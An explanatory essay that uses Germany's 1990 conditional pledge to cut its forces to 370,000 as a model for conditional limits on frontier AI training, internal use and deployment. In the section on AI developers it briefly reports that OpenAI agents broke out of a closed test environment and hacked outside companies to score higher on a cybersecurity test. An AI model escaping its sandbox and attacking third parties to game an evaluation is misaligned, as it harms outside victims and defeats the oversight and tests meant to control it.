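# Conditional commitments: Germany's 1990 troop ceiling and limits on AI deployment

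## Arms treaties, AI developers and the problem of going first

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds its maker only if a stated event happens. Between rivals, that event is usually the others accepting limits of their own. In 1990, Germany made such a promise when it agreed to cut its armed forces to 370,000 troops, starting once a separate European treaty on heavy weapons took effect. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now face a similar problem in deciding whether to accept limits before their rivals do.

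A government or company may be willing to accept a limit but refuse to go first, because a rival that hasn't accepted it can use the interval to get ahead. If they all reason this way, none will accept the limit, even if each would prefer that all of them did. A conditional commitment lets a party promise now to accept a limit without being the only one bound by it. The obligation begins later, when an event called the trigger occurs.

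People inside the AI companies have described their position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The blogger thezvi reprints their text in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

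### Europe in 1990

From 1949 to 1990 Germany was divided into West Germany, which belonged to the US-led NATO alliance, and East Germany, which belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and by the following spring unification was close. The two German governments could not complete it alone because France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States still held rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole from the Second World War. All six governments signed a settlement in Moscow on September 12, 1990. The *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991), commonly called the Two Plus Four Treaty, ended the four powers' rights and gave the united Germany full sovereignty, including the right to belong to alliances. Germany unified on October 3.

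At that moment the Soviet Union had 363,700 military personnel in eastern Germany, its largest force outside its own borders. The figure comes from *The European Context*, part of a US Defense Department history that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online. DW's *Remembering Russia's Retreat* (2004) gives about 340,000, along with 207,000 civilian staff and family members. The Soviet government agreed to withdraw all its troops by the end of 1994. It would then face a larger Germany that was free to stay in NATO, so Moscow had an obvious reason to worry about how many soldiers Germany would keep.

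Meanwhile, 22 states, 16 from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, had been negotiating in Vienna since March 1989 over the heavy equipment an army needs for a surprise attack: tanks, other armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The resulting Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE treaty, limited how many of these weapons each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The ceiling for tanks was 20,000 per alliance. Both alliances were above it in November 1990, when the Warsaw Pact states declared 33,191 tanks and the NATO states 25,091. Germany had 7,133 of these, more than any other NATO member. The treaty's ceilings did not cover soldiers, so limiting the size of the German army required a separate commitment.

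### How a treaty comes to bind

Governments bring a large treaty into effect in steps, and the steps matter here because Germany tied its promise to the last of them.

The first step in joining a major treaty is signature, which settles the text and shows that a government intends to proceed, but does not yet bind the state to the contents. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* calls this signature subject to ratification and distinguishes it from a simpler form, common in routine business between two states, in which signing alone binds them. Even before ratification, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the international rules about treaties, requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join.

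A state ratifies a treaty by telling the other states that it consents to it. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. The government then sends a formal document to the depositary, the government or organization that records which states have ratified. The Netherlands was the depositary for the CFE treaty.

A state that ratifies a treaty is not bound by its main obligations until the treaty enters into force, and the drafters can choose the conditions for that. Many treaties require a set number of ratifications. Some also require that certain kinds of state be among them, or add a waiting period. The participation threshold is the number or list of parties that must join before anyone has to comply. If the treaty does not specify a rule, the Vienna Convention's default is that every negotiating state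 must have consented. The CFE negotiators wrote this strict rule into their text, a copy of which FAS holds. The treaty would enter into force ten days after all the listed states had deposited their ratifications.

A clause like that turns each ratification into a conditional commitment. The United States ratified on December 26, 1991, but for more than six months afterward it did not have to cut weapons under the treaty, because other signatories had not finished ratifying it. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has given its consent a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force, and uses "party" for a state for which the treaty is in force. The clause protects states that ratify early, but it also lets any state on the list keep the rest waiting. A listed state that refuses to join at all is called a holdout.

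In the CFE case the wait was nearly two years. On November 18, 1990, the day before the signing, the delegations exchanged data on their forces, and the Soviet figures were far below earlier ones. American officials put the gap at 20,000 to 40,000 items of equipment. Soviet diplomats replied that their army had destroyed, exported or converted some of it and had moved much of the rest east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. They also argued that weapons newly assigned to naval units fell outside the limits. The dispute threatened ratification, according to another chapter of the Defense Department history on the FAS site. Then the Soviet Union broke up, and its successor states had to form governments and settle their military relations with Russia before they could ratify the treaty. The signatories held four extraordinary conferences between June 1991 and July 1992 to deal with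 these problems.

Governments can apply a treaty provisionally, following all or part of it before it enters into force. This is a weaker commitment, since a state can normally end it by giving notice that it does not intend to join. The CFE states used it twice. FAS's *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) put some clauses into effect for 12 months from the day of signature, including the rules for a joint consultative group but not the weapons ceilings. Later, with ratifications still missing, the states agreed to apply the whole treaty for 120 days from July 17, 1992 (FAS, *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1992). In December, a British minister told Parliament that many of them had felt a few slow ratifiers should not hold up the rest any longer (Hansard, 1992). Belarus and Kazakhstan were the last to ratify,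 on October 30, and the treaty entered into force on November 9.

The treaty could be said to have "started" on either of two dates, which are easy to confuse. FAS's *The Treaty and the Mission*, from the same official history, gives July 1992 as the date of entry into force, but only provisional application began that month. The mistake is understandable because the July agreement had practical effects. British teams carried out 21 inspections in former Warsaw Pact countries during the 120 days, and the three-year period for cutting weapons began on November 14, as soon as those days were over. Still, anyone who makes a promise conditional on "entry into force" needs to know which date is meant.

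### AI developers and what they could limit

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

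A company can restrain itself at several points in the life of a model. A training limit restricts the long computation in which the model acquires its abilities. OpenAI imposed one on itself in the summer of 2026, though no competitor had to do the same. Its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

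A limit on internal use lets a company train a model but restricts what the company's own staff and systems may do with it. For example, a rule might bar a new model from writing code for its successor until outside testers have examined the new model. Such a rule would be a considerable burden. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

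A deployment limit restricts the release of a model to users outside the company, through an app, paid access for other firms' software, or a download. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A rule that kept such a model from the public until the software makers had fixed the flaws would be a deployment limit.

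Which of these limits a developer accepts determines what it can still do. A developer that limits only deployment can keep training models and use an unreleased one to help build the next, so it might end the period of restraint with a larger lead than it had at the start. A deployment limit also would not have prevented the OpenAI incident, which happened during internal testing. Pacing, the word in the title of the employees' letter, usually means slowing the growth of capability enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development, which is broader than any one of these limits.

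### Two descriptions of the race

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to defect means to press ahead while others hold back, or to break a promise to hold back. Parties defect for different reasons in two standard situations.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A side that defects gains a lead if its rival holds back and avoids falling behind if its rival races. Both therefore defect, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and defects only because it fears being the only one to hold back.

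Axios calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Those conditions also hold in an assurance game. The difference is that a developer who knew every rival had stopped would stop too in an assurance game, but would take the lead in a prisoner's dilemma. Signatures on a petition do not show which a developer would do, and the answer could differ from one company to the next.

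Europe around 1990 looks closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. The US Army in Europe shrank from 217,000 personnel in 1990 to 92,200 three years later, and Soviet troops were going home over the same years. Much of this happened before the CFE treaty was fully ratified. Money and the Gulf War explain part of it, but governments that are already withdrawing also have little to gain by cheating on a promise to withdraw. In that situation, a believable conditional commitment removes the main reason to defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to cheat remains after the commitment is triggered, so somebody has to detect cheating and penalize it.

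### Promises, threats, trades and forecasts

Conditional commitments are easy to confuse with other statements that contain an "if". (An escape clause is a close relative that runs in the opposite direction: the promise binds from the start, and a party may loosen it if others do not show the same restraint.)

A threat can be conditional too, as in "If you station more missiles, we will station more," and the speaker may mean it just as seriously as a promise. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the other side would complain if the speaker did not follow through. A country would have a grievance if promised troop cuts never came, but it would be relieved if threatened missiles never arrived. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Germany's promise implied that without a CFE treaty there might be no cut, and that may not have sounded friendly to Moscow. But keeping an army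 at its present size withholds a benefit rather than adding a new harm.

Unlike an immediate exchange, a conditional commitment requires each side to trust the other over time. Two governments can exchange ratification documents in the same room, but they cannot exchange troop reductions that way. The Soviet withdrawal was to last until 1994 and the German cuts would also take years, so each side had to rely on the other's word while carrying out its own part. A promise not to release a model has the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form, because the company has to keep the promise every day and could release the model within hours.

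Forecasts cause the most confusion in the AI debate. Altman told a podcast in 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. When OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, it likewise said it believed frontier model development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. These are predictions about what may become necessary, so if OpenAI never slowed down, its leaders might have been wrong, but they would not have broken their word. To make this a conditional commitment, the company would have to name an event that others could check and what it would do in response. It could say, for instance, that it will hold back any model above a stated level of capability once Anthropic and Google have accepted the same limit.

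## Germany's troop ceiling of 1990 and what it waited for

Germany's promise depended on an event that others could check. On August 30, 1990, at the arms talks in Vienna, the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, promised that a united Germany would reduce its armed forces. He tied the first cuts to a treaty that the negotiators had not yet finished. Two weeks later, the six governments in the unification talks copied his statement into Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty. The *Gesetz zu dem Vertrag vom 12. September 1990* (1990), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal law gazette, contains the official text in German, English, French and Russian.

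### The numbers

In the statement's first sentence, West Germany "undertakes to reduce the personnel strength" of the united country's armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years. The figure covers ground, air and naval forces. It meant a cut of about a third, according to the German government's *White Paper 1994* (1994).

Within that total, no more than 345,000 could belong to the ground and air forces, which left 25,000 places for the navy if those forces used their full allowance. The Vienna talks dealt only with ground and air forces, so Germany went beyond their scope by counting its navy as well. Under the lower limit alone, a German government could have moved soldiers into the navy on paper, much as the Soviet Union soon did with some of its heavy weapons, while under the total alone it could have shrunk the navy and kept a larger army.

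The statement does not define personnel. A year later, the German government wrote in the memorandum to its CFE ratification bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 19. November 1990* (1991), that the figures meant active personnel, which would leave out reservists who are not on duty. This reading is reasonable, but it comes from the government that made the promise. The CFE negotiators defined tanks more carefully. In the treaty text that FAS holds, a tracked vehicle counts as a battle tank only if it weighs at least 16.5 metric tons and carries a gun of at least 75 millimeters that can rotate 360 degrees.

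It is also unclear how long the German limit was meant to last. The CFE treaty's limits on weapons apply from 40 months after entry into force "and thereafter". Genscher's statement has no such wording and no end date. It calls 370,000 an "overall ceiling", which suggests a lasting limit, since a one-time reduction would not need a ceiling. But a government that wanted to expand its forces many years later could argue that it had promised only to reduce them to 370,000.

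### What the condition governed

The second sentence contains the condition that the reduction "will commence on the entry into force of the first CFE agreement". In August 1990 that agreement had no final text or date. On the day Genscher spoke, the Soviet delegation proposed new and tighter limits on tanks in Central Europe, which the other side did not accept. American and Soviet ministers settled the last big disputes only in October, according to FAS's *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US congressional committee's report on the treaty. Germany had therefore tied its reduction to an agreement whose contents it did not yet know, and any first CFE agreement, even a weak one, would have met the condition.

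The wording suggests that only the timing of Germany's promise depended on the CFE treaty taking effect. Genscher said that Germany undertakes to cut its forces, and then said in a separate sentence when the cuts would begin, rather than saying that Germany would cut them *if* a CFE treaty entered into force. On this reading, the undertaking existed from the day he gave it, and only the start of the cuts had to wait. If the whole promise had depended on the CFE treaty, Germany would have owed nothing until that treaty took effect and could have recruited as it liked in the meantime. The Two Plus Four Treaty, which contained the promise, took effect on March 15, 1991, almost 20 months before the CFE treaty did.

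The two readings differ little in practice, because the deadline depends on the same event. According to the German government's memorandum, the cuts were to begin when the CFE treaty entered into force and end three to four years later. The congressional committee counts from the same point. (The English text does not quite exclude counting from August 1990, which would have put the deadline in 1994 at the latest.) If the CFE treaty had collapsed, Germany's promise would have remained valid, but neither the starting date nor the deadline would have arrived, because Genscher gave no fallback date for beginning the cuts.

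Even on the narrower reading, other governments, including Moscow, would have had good reason to protest if Germany had enlarged its forces while waiting for the trigger. Germany had undertaken to shrink them to 370,000, so enlarging them would have gone against its word even though it would have missed no deadline.

### The Soviet withdrawal and the other armies

Article 4 links the German cuts to the departure of Soviet troops, but more loosely. In it, the two German governments and the Soviet Union state that a separate treaty will regulate the troops' stay and withdrawal. The withdrawal is to be complete by the end of 1994, "in connection with the implementation of the undertaking" on German troop numbers. A comma in the English text leaves some doubt about whether this phrase refers to the withdrawal or to the separate treaty, but the German word order attaches it to the withdrawal.

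Article 4 links Germany's troop cuts to the Soviet withdrawal with the phrase "in connection with", which is much weaker than "if". It records that the governments saw the two as belonging together, so either side could complain if the other fell behind. It does not entitle the Soviet Union to stay if Germany failed to make its cuts, or release Germany from making them if Soviet troops stayed too long.

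The dates made this loose link riskier for Moscow than it may have seemed in 1990. The Soviet withdrawal had a fixed deadline, but Germany's deadline depended on when the CFE treaty took effect. In September 1991 the German government thought this might happen at the end of that year at the earliest. Germany would then have had to complete its cuts between late 1994 and late 1995, close to the Soviet departure. But the treaty entered into force in November 1992, which gave Germany until November 1995, or even November 1996. The longer the treaty was delayed, the less the arrangement resembled a simultaneous exchange and the more it required Moscow to act first. Germany did not use the extra time, and planned to reach 370,000 by the end of 1994.

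Germany's commitment was linked most weakly to limits on other countries' troops. In the last sentence of the statement, Germany "assumes" that the other states will also contribute in later negotiations, "including measures to limit personnel strengths". The German verb phrase, *geht davon aus*, is the ordinary way to state a premise. If the premise had proved false, Germany would have had reason to feel let down, but the sentence would not have excused it from cutting its own forces.

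German diplomats also tried to strengthen this expectation through the CFE treaty. Article XVIII obliges the parties to keep negotiating towards an agreement that includes troop limits, and to seek to finish by a conference in Helsinki in 1992. The government told the Deutscher Bundestag that the article came about largely on German initiative. The article doesn't oblige the parties to reach an agreement, but it gave Germany a forum and a target date.

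Germany's partners also accepted a limit straight away. On the day they signed the CFE treaty, all the parties declared that they would not increase the authorized peacetime strength of their forces in the treaty area during the follow-on talks (White House, *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces*, 1990). This commitment applied from the day of signing because, unlike a companion declaration on naval aircraft, it has no clause delaying its effect until the treaty enters into force. The limit was modest, since it froze the number of posts each government had approved and did not require any government to cut its forces.

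The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2025), in *Zur Personalstärke der deutschen Streitkräfte im Lichte des Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrags*, describes the German pledge and the duty to hold follow-on talks as "synallagmatic", a legal term for obligations that two sides exchange for each other. That seems right about the politics, but it may claim too much for the text. Even if there was an exchange, Germany received a promise to negotiate, and it had to make its own cuts whether or not the negotiations succeeded. They did succeed in July 1992, four months before the German cuts had to begin, when the CFE states agreed on troop limits for all of them in the *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength* (1992, held by CVCE).

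### How the number came about

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop cuts in Central Europe. The talks failed mainly because the two sides could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact already had there. When the CFE talks replaced these negotiations, Western governments wanted to concentrate on equipment, because it was hard to decide which people counted as troops and to verify a ceiling on them.

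The Warsaw Pact still wanted a limit on personnel, and at first proposed 700,000 to 750,000 for each alliance in Central Europe. In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed a narrower limit of 275,000 each for American and Soviet troops stationed on other countries' territory in Europe. The Soviet government countered with 350,000 for all stationed forces. In January 1990 Bush lowered his figure to 195,000 each in Central Europe, with 30,000 more Americans allowed elsewhere in Europe, and the Soviet government accepted in February. Neither Western offer would have limited German soldiers in Germany.

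By then the Berlin Wall had fallen. Both sides had worked out their balance of forces on the assumption that East Germany would remain in the Warsaw Pact, but a united Germany in NATO would move East Germany's territory and soldiers to the Western side. The talks made little progress in the spring of 1990, and FAS's committee report attributes much of this to Soviet concern about German unification and the future size of the German army.

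The Soviet Union wanted a ceiling on that army but faced two obstacles. The Western governments did not want the CFE treaty to cover troops in their home countries, and the West German government did not want the treaty to "singularize" Germany by imposing a limit that no other state had. A limit on Germany alone would have recalled the Treaty of Versailles, which capped the German army at 100,000 men after the First World War. In its 1991 memorandum, the German government said more soberly that it had wanted to avoid a special position and to make its own obligation part of an agreement that limited everyone's troops.

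The two sides also disagreed on the number. In June 1990 the Soviet side proposed a ceiling of 200,000 to 250,000 troops for the united Germany. On July 16, during a visit to the Soviet Union, Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered 370,000, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted. They also agreed that the reduction would begin when the CFE treaty entered into force, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, which draw on a 1992 history of the negotiations by Nikolaus Meyer-Landrut. The condition was therefore part of the original bargain.

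The steps from that meeting to the treaty dealt with Bonn's objection. The two leaders struck the deal between themselves, but Genscher announced it in Vienna before all the states at the arms talks, with East Germany's agreement, and presented it as "a significant German contribution" to reductions across Europe. The governments then quoted his announcement in the Two Plus Four Treaty. This put the ceiling in the settlement, as Moscow wanted, and let Bonn point out that no foreign power had dictated it.

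Moscow also received commitments beyond the troop ceiling. In the same Article 3, the German governments reaffirmed that they would not make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Under Article 5, only German units outside NATO's command structure could be stationed in eastern Germany until the Soviet troops had left. During that time, the American, British and French forces in Berlin could not grow beyond their size when the treaty was signed. Afterward, German units assigned to NATO could be stationed in eastern Germany without nuclear weapon carriers, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons were barred. In September, Kohl also agreed to pay 12 billion Deutschmarks toward the costs of the withdrawal, including housing for the returning soldiers, and to lend another 3 billion without interest.

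In return, the Soviet Union gave up its rights in Germany, agreed to bring its troops home and accepted that the united country could belong to NATO. The troop ceiling addressed Soviet fears of the German army itself more directly than any other part of the package, though it can look minor beside these concessions. According to the committee's report, Kohl's pledge resolved the problem in principle.

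In September 1990 the American and Soviet foreign ministers dropped the planned ceiling on their countries' stationed forces, because the Soviet Union was withdrawing from Central and Eastern Europe anyway. When the CFE treaty was ready for signature in November, Germany was the only party that had promised to reduce its troops, a position it had wanted to avoid.

### A statement inside a treaty

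A 2026 paper from the Deutscher Bundestag treats the whole Two Plus Four Treaty as a treaty under international law. It is less certain that Germany's troop ceiling is a legal obligation, because Article 3 takes the unusual form of reporting a statement rather than imposing a limit itself. The article quotes West Germany's statement in Vienna that Germany would have no more than 370,000 troops, and adds that East Germany has associated itself with the statement. France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States then "take note" of it.

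Part of the explanation is that West Germany was making a promise about the armed forces of a united Germany that would not exist until October 3. Under Article 8, the united Germany would ratify the treaty, which would then apply to it. This settles who is responsible for the statement, but not what legal force it has.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages set out arguments for and against a legal duty. Against it, they note that the pledge is not part of the CFE treaty or mentioned in its text. Germany repeated the pledge in a separate declaration when it signed, and such declarations usually have only political weight or clarify what a treaty means. To "undertake" something can also be a political act. And most of the Two Plus Four Treaty refers to duties Germany already had, such as those under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, rather than creating new ones.

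Other parts of the documents support this view. On Germany's borders, the four powers "take *formal* note" of German commitments, but in Article 3 they only "take note". The difference is clearer in the German text, which uses *förmlich entgegennehmen* (formally receive) for the borders and *zur Kenntnis nehmen* (take cognizance) in Article 3. The same diplomats required Germany and Poland to confirm their border in a treaty "binding under international law". In June 1991, to settle the dispute over its naval units' weapons, the Soviet government issued a declaration stating that it was legally binding, would take effect with the CFE treaty and would last as long as the treaty did. Germany could have added a similar sentence to its troop pledge but did not.

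The main argument on the other side comes from the purpose of the treaty. The ceiling mattered a great deal to the success of unification, and Germany negotiated it above all with the Soviet Union, the state that most wanted it. It would be odd if a central term of the settlement bound nobody. The wording of Article 4 also supports this argument. There, in the treaty's own words rather than in the quotation, the Soviet Union and both German states together refer to "the undertaking" in Article 3, and the German text has *Verpflichtungen*, or obligations.

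The German government has described the pledge inconsistently. In 1991 it listed the pledge among three "political declarations" that accompanied the CFE treaty, but in its 1994 White Paper it called 370,000 the "contractually agreed ceiling". That wording might be imprecise drafting, but it is hard to reconcile with a purely political promise.

The form looks like a deliberate compromise, and leaving the commitment's legal status open probably suited both governments. The wording alone suggests a political commitment, though the circumstances make it a very serious one. Its legal status made little practical difference for the first few years, because Moscow could respond to a broken promise by slowing the withdrawal of the several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers still in eastern Germany. Once those soldiers had left, Moscow would have to rely on the text.

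### Soldiers on one side, tanks on the other

Germany promised to reduce its troops once the CFE treaty, which limited weapons rather than troops, entered into force. Every party could obey the treaty without any country besides Germany dismissing soldiers. A more obvious design would have had Germany cut its troops once the other countries were bound to cut theirs.

That design was not available in 1990. Sixteen years of talks on troop numbers had failed, and the Western governments had kept their home armies out of the new negotiations. If Germany had waited for a treaty on soldiers, it might have waited indefinitely, so Moscow would have had little reason to accept such a promise. The weapons treaty was close to completion and addressed the danger that worried Western governments most, a surprise attack with massed armor. The Soviet Union also had to make the largest cuts under it, destroying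 more equipment than all the NATO countries combined. Germany would begin to reduce its army when the Soviet Union, which had the largest army in Europe, was legally obliged to give up much of its heavy equipment.

The two schedules also matched. The CFE parties had 40 months from entry into force to bring their weapons down to the limits, with a quarter of the reductions due after 16 months and 60% after 28. Germany had three to four years, or 36 to 48 months. If both sides kept to their timetables, Germany would reduce its troops over roughly the same period in which the Soviet Union scrapped its tanks. Germany's cuts were due to start once the other parties were bound by the treaty, even though those parties would not yet have finished their own reductions.

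The mismatch left the limits on troops weaker than the limits on weapons. CFE inspectors had the right to check the numbers of weapons, but the German statement gave nobody the right to count German soldiers. Germany's firmest condition applied to other countries' weapons, although Bonn cared most about reciprocal limits on troops. Its condition on troops was the weakest, resting on the word "assumes" and a duty to keep talking.

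### Who controlled the trigger

The CFE treaty could not enter into force until all 22 listed states, including Germany, had ratified it. Germany could therefore have postponed its own troop cuts by not ratifying. Neither its signature nor Genscher's statement obliged it to ratify.

This is a weakness in the drafting, because a promise to act after an event is weaker if the promisor can prevent the event. Germany's domestic procedure offered several opportunities to do so. Ratification required a law approved by both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The Bundesrat had a say because the treaty gave foreign inspectors tax privileges, which could affect the states' revenue.

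Germany acted on the two treaties at very different speeds. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 12. September 1990* (1990) records that three parliamentary groups, including the opposition Social Democrats, introduced the bill on the Two Plus Four Treaty on October 1, 1990. It became law ten days later. The CFE bill did not reach the Bundestag until September 1991, ten months after the treaty was signed. The dispute over Soviet weapons had held up ratification until June, and the German government marked the bill as especially urgent when sending it to the Bundesrat in August, so the delay isn't evidence of stalling.

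Germany had good reasons not to use its veto. Blocking the CFE treaty would have let it keep its extra soldiers for longer, but it was planning to shrink its army anyway. A veto would also have released the Soviet Union from the limits on its tanks while Soviet troops were still on German soil, angered Germany's allies, and ended any prospect of the later agreement on everyone's troops.

The Soviet Union was also on the list, so both main parties held a veto, and each would have lost something it wanted by using it. Moscow could have kept its tanks by refusing to ratify, but then the German cuts would never have taken effect. That gave it one more reason to ratify a treaty that many of its generals had little reason to like.

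That reasoning does not apply to the other 20 states. Iceland and Luxembourg, for example, had no part in the bargain between Kohl and Gorbachev, yet either could have delayed the German reduction for reasons unrelated to the German army. The list of states could also change. Belarus and Kazakhstan, the last to ratify, were not yet independent when Genscher spoke.

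## What became of the condition, from 1990 to today

The condition for starting Germany's troop cuts was not met until November 1992. By then the Soviet Union, which had wanted the German promise more than anyone, no longer existed.

### Disputes over Soviet weapons

Ratification stalled first over the weapons that the Soviet army had moved east of the Urals before the signing. The American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed on a settlement in Lisbon on June 1, 1991, and all the signatories endorsed it two weeks later, according to FAS. The Soviet government promised, in a political declaration outside the treaty, to destroy or convert 14,500 of these weapons by the end of 1995.

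Russia took over most of this obligation but had done only about a third of the work by the deadline, according to Wallner (1997) in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*. Russian officials blamed the cost, which they put at about 30 million Deutschmarks. In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new target date of 2000 and relaxed the rules. Under certain conditions, Russia could now leave vehicles in the open with their hoods up to decay.

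Moscow had also reassigned some army units to the navy and argued that their weapons no longer counted. Under the June 1991 settlement, it kept those units but agreed to count their weapons and make room for them by cutting elsewhere. This promise was legally binding, unlike the one about the Urals, but the problem came back. In the autumn of 1995, Russia and Ukraine both announced that they could not meet all their obligations on time, partly because they had not yet divided the Black Sea Fleet and its marines and coastal units. Wallner notes that both countries would have been over their limits if the fleet's weapons had counted.

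The settlement achieved its immediate purpose of getting national parliaments to act. Czechoslovakia ratified in July 1991, and the Hungarian and Bulgarian parliaments gave their approval in September. Romania held back, partly because it wanted to keep pace with the main signatories. If every government had waited for the others, none would have ratified, but Romania was an exception.

### The trigger survives the Soviet Union

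In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, but afterward the Soviet republics took power from the central government one by one. The other signatories had to consider whether a Soviet ratification would bind republics that were about to leave. FAS records that Genscher was reportedly seeking assurances from the republics, Ukraine in particular, that they would take on their share of the Soviet obligations. Germany was therefore trying to bring about the event that would start its own troop cuts, which is further evidence that it was not stalling.

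The signatories improvised a good deal in handling the break-up. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty area, which the Joint Consultative Group, the standing committee of all the parties, dealt with "pragmatically" (Zellner and Dunay 1998, *When the Past Meets the Future*). The eight remaining new states with territory west of the Urals had to divide a Soviet allowance that included 13,150 tanks, and each wanted as much of it as possible. In Tashkent in May 1992, they agreed that Russia would get 6,400 tanks, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800, and that the other five would share the small remainder. The number of states that had to ratify the treaty rose from 22 to 29.

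Germany's promise did not have to change when the Soviet Union broke up, because Genscher had tied the cuts to an event without naming the states that had to bring it about. If he had promised to cut German forces once *the Soviet Union* was bound, lawyers would have had to argue over whether Russia's ratification was enough or whether Ukraine's and Kazakhstan's counted too. The drawback of his wording was that seven more governments could now delay the event.

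The last delay came from applying the condition literally. The provisional application that began in July 1992 did not count as entry into force, so Germany's three to four years to reduce its troops did not begin until November 9. For nearly four months, the other parties were carrying out the agreement while Germany had no duty to start its reductions.

### Cuts that began before the trigger

Germany did not use that freedom. It had begun to shrink its forces long before the treaty required it to.

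Unification added about 100,000 active East German soldiers to West Germany's armed forces. The government described the reduction to 370,000 as a cut of about a third, so the combined forces must have started at roughly 550,000. In late 1991, the Senate committee report that FAS holds described the German pledge as a cut of 100,000, to 370,000, which implies that about 470,000 soldiers were left by then. The committee may have been using a loose figure, but if it was right, Germany had made more than 40% of the reduction a year before the trigger.

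Germany's plans also suggest that it probably wasn't cutting troops because of the ceiling. The government meant to reach 370,000 well before its deadline and then keep cutting. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite a Bundeswehr (German armed forces) plan from September 1994 that already assumed a target of 340,000 active soldiers, 30,000 below the ceiling.

The Soviet withdrawal had its own schedule. It slowed at times because, Soviet officials said, there was not enough housing for the returning soldiers, and they asked Germany to pay for more. Russia took over the withdrawal after 1991 and brought the last troops home at the end of August 1994, four months before the deadline. Germany then had more than a year left to meet its own commitment. Moscow's deadline came first, but in practice the two armies shrank at the same time, so neither side had to rely on the written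 terms.

Robert Zoellick, the chief American negotiator in the unification talks, suggested as early as September 1990 that the condition mattered little. When Senator Joe Biden asked him whether the German pledge was legally binding, Zoellick replied that it was a political commitment and that it stood whether or not there was a CFE treaty. The reference to the treaty only set the starting date, he said, and if the treaty failed, he expected Germany to keep its word "by picking another date to begin". The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, which quote this testimony, add that the question of legal force probably had little practical importance at the time, because nobody seriously doubted that Germany would reduce its forces.

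There is little evidence that the condition pushed other states to ratify either. The Soviet government had an incentive to ratify, since that would bring the German cuts closer. But the treaty's opponents in Moscow lost power because their coup failed, and the successor states' reasons for ratifying in 1992 had more to do with dividing the Soviet army and winning recognition abroad. By the time the condition was met, the government that had bargained for the German cuts had been gone for almost a year.

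The condition seems to have mattered mainly in the summer of 1990, when it made the promise easier for Bonn to give. It linked the limit to a treaty among 22 states, which helped to answer Bonn's objection to being singled out. Without some such arrangement, Bonn might have refused a ceiling, and Moscow might then have held up unification or the arms talks. There is little evidence that the condition affected how Germany kept the promise.

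That is a real achievement, but it makes the German case weaker evidence about harder cases. Germany wanted a smaller army, its allies were shrinking theirs, and the Soviet Union, which it had been arming against, was withdrawing its troops. We can't tell from this case whether a conditional promise would hold back a party that badly wanted to go ahead.

### What the other states accepted

Germany had assumed that the other CFE states would also accept limits on their troops. They accepted them in Helsinki on July 10, 1992, in an agreement usually called CFE-1A. It is politically binding and sets a national ceiling for each state's ground and air forces in Europe. Germany's ceiling is 345,000, the figure Genscher had given in Vienna.

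Each government chose its own ceiling, however, and some set theirs so far above their plans that it was unlikely to change what they did. The American ceiling was 250,000, but a year earlier General John Galvin, the commander of NATO's forces in Europe, had told the Senate committee that the United States planned to have 150,000 military personnel in Europe by 1995.

Compliance was therefore easy. By 1996 the CFE states had together reduced their forces by well over a million people. Only Azerbaijan is known to have exceeded its ceiling, and it corrected this within months. Wallner attributes the reductions more to tight budgets than to the agreement, and Zellner and Dunay remark that CFE-1A was "widely regarded as unimportant". But it meant that from July 1992 Germany was no longer the only state with a declared limit on its troops, as Bonn had asked.

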